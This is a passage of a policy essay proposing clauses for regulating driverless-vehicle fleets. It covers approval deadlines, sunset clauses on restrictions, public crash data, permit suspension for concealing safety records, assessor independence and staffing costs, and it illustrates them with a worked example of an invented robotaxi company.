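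Abolishing deadlines might not stop regulators from rushing. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that about 15% of American drug approvals come in December, almost twice an even share, although no official deadline falls then. In Japan, China and South Korea, approvals also rise in the week before the Lunar New Year. Drugs approved before such dates had more reports of serious harm. Cohen and colleagues estimated that 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year resulted, but they couldn't observe the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

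The bunching is well established, and the harm is plausible but probably smaller than the first estimates. A drafter can keep the deadline and remove some of the pressure by not tying the agency's budget to meeting it and by letting officials take longer if they say why. Cohen and colleagues also suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators recheck some drugs approved during busy periods before giving final permission. This would work well for driverless vehicles. If the agency approves a larger fleet in the last ten days before a deadline, the company could start with half the increase until a second engineer has checked the decision.

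A cautious official can get around a deadline by returning the application as incomplete, which restarts the clock. Carpenter and colleagues noted that an FDA rejection just before a deadline often returns the work to the company, at much less risk to the agency's reputation. The agency should have to list everything missing in a single notice within ten days. A company could also exploit the deadline by filing ten applications in one week, so a missed deadline shouldn't count as approval. Federal rules treat some upgrades to mobile-phone masts as approved if a city hasn't decided within 60 days, but a wrongly approved antenna is much less dangerous than a wrongly approved fleet.

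### Restrictions that end unless somebody renews them

> 6. Every cap, ban or exclusion ends two years after it starts unless the agency renews it and publishes the evidence for doing so. When one ends, the company moves up one stage.

This clause would have made officials defend California's exclusion of heavy trucks five times in 12 years. California already limits testing permits to two years, but that limit applies to permissions rather than restrictions. The DMV also restarts the two years whenever it approves a wider driverless test, on the ground that the reports and test data keep it informed.

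Legislators call such an expiry date a sunset clause. Bar-Siman-Tov (2018), in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, notes that people often recommend these clauses for experimenting with laws, but that few empirical studies of them exist. Results are mixed in the cases that are easy to check. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976 to force reviews of its agencies. About three dozen states had similar laws by the early 1980s, but roughly a third of them later dropped or suspended theirs because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom closed anything important. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Its 1994 ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004.

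The fees that drug companies pay the FDA also expire every five years unless Congress renews them, as Third Way's *Ten Things You Need to Know About the FDA User Fee Reauthorizations* explains. Congress has done so every time. The companies want quick reviews, and the agency would lose reviewers without the money.

These cases suggest that the outcome depends mostly on who would fight for a renewal. When a cap on robotaxis is about to expire, the company will campaign hard to let it lapse, while each resident has little at stake. A sunset clause on restrictions therefore tends to favor the industry. To counter this, an expired cap should move a company up one stage rather than remove every limit, and the agency should announce each expiry six months ahead. The clause also needs an exception for companies that owe the agency data, or a company could withhold evidence and wait for the cap to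 expire.

Officials can defeat the clause by reusing the same paragraph to justify renewing every restriction. Requiring them to cite evidence gathered since the last renewal would help, but only if that evidence can show whether the restriction is still needed. Ranchordás argues in *Experimental regulations and regulatory sandboxes* that governments often design legal experiments so badly that nobody can tell whether the new rule caused a result or whether the result would hold in other places. If a state lifted its cap everywhere at once and more lanes were blocked the next year, it could not tell whether lifting the cap was the cause.

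The agency could instead pick six of 12 similar districts at random, lift the cap there first, and compare the number of blocked lanes in the two groups. Cars crossing district boundaries would make the comparison slightly less accurate. Companies confined to the other six districts might complain of unequal treatment, so the law should authorise the trial explicitly and keep it short.

### Open data, and the price of hiding it

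> 7. Companies report every crash, every mile and every blocked road, by software version and type of road, and the agency publishes the reports within 30 days. Qualified researchers can see the recordings under a confidentiality agreement.

NHTSA already publishes useful crash reports. It received 517 reports of crashes involving an ADS between June 2025, when its revised reporting order took effect, and the end of that year. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had prompted seven recalls and contributed to seven formal investigations. But without mileage data, outsiders can't turn these reports into a crash rate. The reporting requirement also depends on an order that the agency can cancel, although the agency is drafting a regulation to replace that order.

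Researchers need the recordings because the written reports are becoming less detailed. California's DMV dropped a proposal to make companies explain the cause of each hard-braking event because the companies would have had to review every case by hand. An outside team could review a random sample by hand to find the causes.

A company can most easily defeat this clause by calling everything confidential. Tesla has had its crash descriptions withheld from NHTSA's published files on this ground. The rule should list the few things that qualify as confidential, such as source code. Competitors and campaigners can also misuse open data, since the company with the most cars will nearly always have the most crashes, so the agency should publish each company's crash rate beside its crash count.

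> 8. A company that knowingly hides or falsifies a safety record loses all its driverless permits for at least six months. A company that corrects its own report within ten days faces no penalty for the mistake.

Fines alone are a weak deterrent when concealment is hard to detect. If hiding a fault saves a company $50 million and the chance of getting caught is one in five, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. NHTSA's maximum fine for a related series of violations was about $139 million in 2025, and Cruise's fines were a tiny fraction of that.

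Suspending permits costs large companies more than small ones without anyone having to set an amount. If every state had this rule, Waymo would lose about $260 million in six months, at half a million rides a week and $20 a ride. A newcomer with 100 cars would lose about $6 million. Since 2000, individuals who deliberately mislead NHTSA about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone have also faced up to 15 years in prison.

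The ten-day allowance is modeled on aviation, where pilots who report their own accidental violations to a confidential NASA scheme within ten days generally avoid a fine or suspension. Without a similar allowance, a company's lawyers would have a strong incentive to check each report for weeks before sending it.

A company could still keep the people who sign its reports from learning about the problems. The rule should therefore treat anything a safety employee knows as known to the company. An official could abuse the clause by threatening a six-month suspension over a clerical error, so the company needs a prompt hearing before someone outside the agency's driverless-vehicle office.

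### Who checks, and where they work next

> 9. The agency picks an assessor for each company at random and pays the assessor from a fund that all permit holders contribute to. Assessors sell nothing else to the industry.

> 10. An official who worked on driverless vehicles takes no pay from the industry or its rivals for a year after leaving. A new official doesn't review a former employer for two years.

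Random assignment and central payment were part of the package of reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors far more honest. A company could defeat random assignment by objecting to one assessor after another until it drew a friendly one, so the rule should allow it a single objection, with a stated reason. An official could also defeat it by keeping the list of eligible assessors very short. Publishing the list and its entry requirements would make this visible.

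The assessor may also learn things that a competitor would pay for. Confidentiality contracts help, and so does barring assessors from taking work with any developer for a year after a review.

American law already imposes a waiting period on bank examiners. A senior examiner who has recently led the supervision of a bank can't work for that bank for a year, even as a consultant. The rule for driverless vehicles has to go further and cover lobbying firms and trade associations, where some officials went when they left for Google's side. It should also cover unions and taxi associations, which have their own reasons to recruit former regulators.

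Even a one-year ban will put off some recruits, and a legislature hostile to the agency could leave it without staff by extending the ban to five years. The agency could pay departing engineers half their salary during the one-year ban. If two engineers with salaries of $250,000 left each year, this would cost $250,000 a year.

### One fleet, from a city to the freeway and back

The table shows how the clauses would apply to an invented company whose ADS causes about half as many injuries as human drivers do.

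| Week | What happens | What the company may run afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency grants the first permit. | 100 cars on one city's streets |
| 20 | The cars reach two million miles with four injury crashes, two too many. | The same |
| 50 | They reach five million miles with nine injury crashes, within the limit of 11. | The same, while the agency reviews the application |
| 58 | The agency approves. The company applies for freeways after 300 varied track trials of lane closures with no entries. | 1,000 cars on the same streets |
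| 66 | The agency approves freeways. | 1,000 cars in the city, of which 100 may use freeways |
| 71 | A car enters a closed freeway lane, the second entry within 30 days. | 1,000 cars in the city, and freeways only with a specialist at the wheel |
| 75 | The company installs new software and starts testing it at real closures. | The same |
| 78 | The cars have passed 750 closures without an entry. | The same, while the agency reviews the evidence |
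| 81 | The agency approves the return. | As in week 66 |

The track trials missed the fault because it was rare. If each of the 100 cars met one closure a week, they met about 500 in five weeks and entered two, or one in 250. Software that fails that often has a 30% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake.

The same 300 trials would therefore be a poor test for the return. To be 95% confident that the new software fails less often than one time in 250, the agency needs about 750 passes without a failure. If the region has 40 closures a night, specialists can drive past 750 in 19 nights. Two failures give only a rough estimate of the old rate, so a careful agency might ask for 1,500 passes. The company is off the freeways for ten weeks, about as long as Waymo was in the summer of 2026, but in this case the public can see why it came back.

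Software that passes the test may still enter some closures. If it enters one in every 1,000 it encounters, a fleet of 100 cars will enter one about every ten weeks, which usually won't be often enough to trigger another restriction. Officials should publish the rate of entries they allow before restricting the cars again, because road workers bear the risk.

The city service continues throughout, provided the assessor finds no similar mistakes in recordings of the cars passing city roadworks. At 16 rides a car each day and $20 a ride, that service earns about $320,000 a day. Having reported the first entry, the company loses ten weeks of freeway rides with 100 cars. If it had deleted the recording of that entry, it would also have lost the city permit for six months, and with it about $58 million in fares.

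### Which clauses need money and staff

The clause on scope, the limit on sanctions and the waiting period cost little beyond the partial salaries. Penalties for concealment cost nothing until a company contests one and the agency needs lawyers. Checking for concealment is also cheap. If the agency picks 60 events from each of ten companies' raw logs every quarter and spends 15 minutes on each event, the work takes 600 hours a year, about a third of one person's time.

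Reviews would take much more staff time. If ten companies each filed six applications a year, and each application took an engineer six weeks, the agency would need about eight engineers working full-time on reviews. NHTSA, which lost some of its few driverless-vehicle specialists in 2025, would have trouble finding them. Renewing restrictions with fresh evidence and publishing usable data every month would add to the work. The assessors' fund keeps their fees off the agency's budget, but agency staff still have to read their reports.

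The deadline and the expiry date are dangerous for an understaffed agency. A deadline without enough reviewers can lead to the rushed approvals that Carpenter and colleagues describe, and an expiry date can end a restriction that officials never had time to examine. According to Psychiatric Times, the 2008 drug study argued that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews as efficient with less risk. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly funded by company fees.

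An agency that can't hire should therefore set longer periods, perhaps 120 days for a decision and three years for a restriction, and shorten them as engineers arrive. Companies would then have a reason to support the agency's budget. The legislature should make the longer periods temporary by law, because an official who prefers to move slowly could otherwise cite the staff shortage indefinitely.
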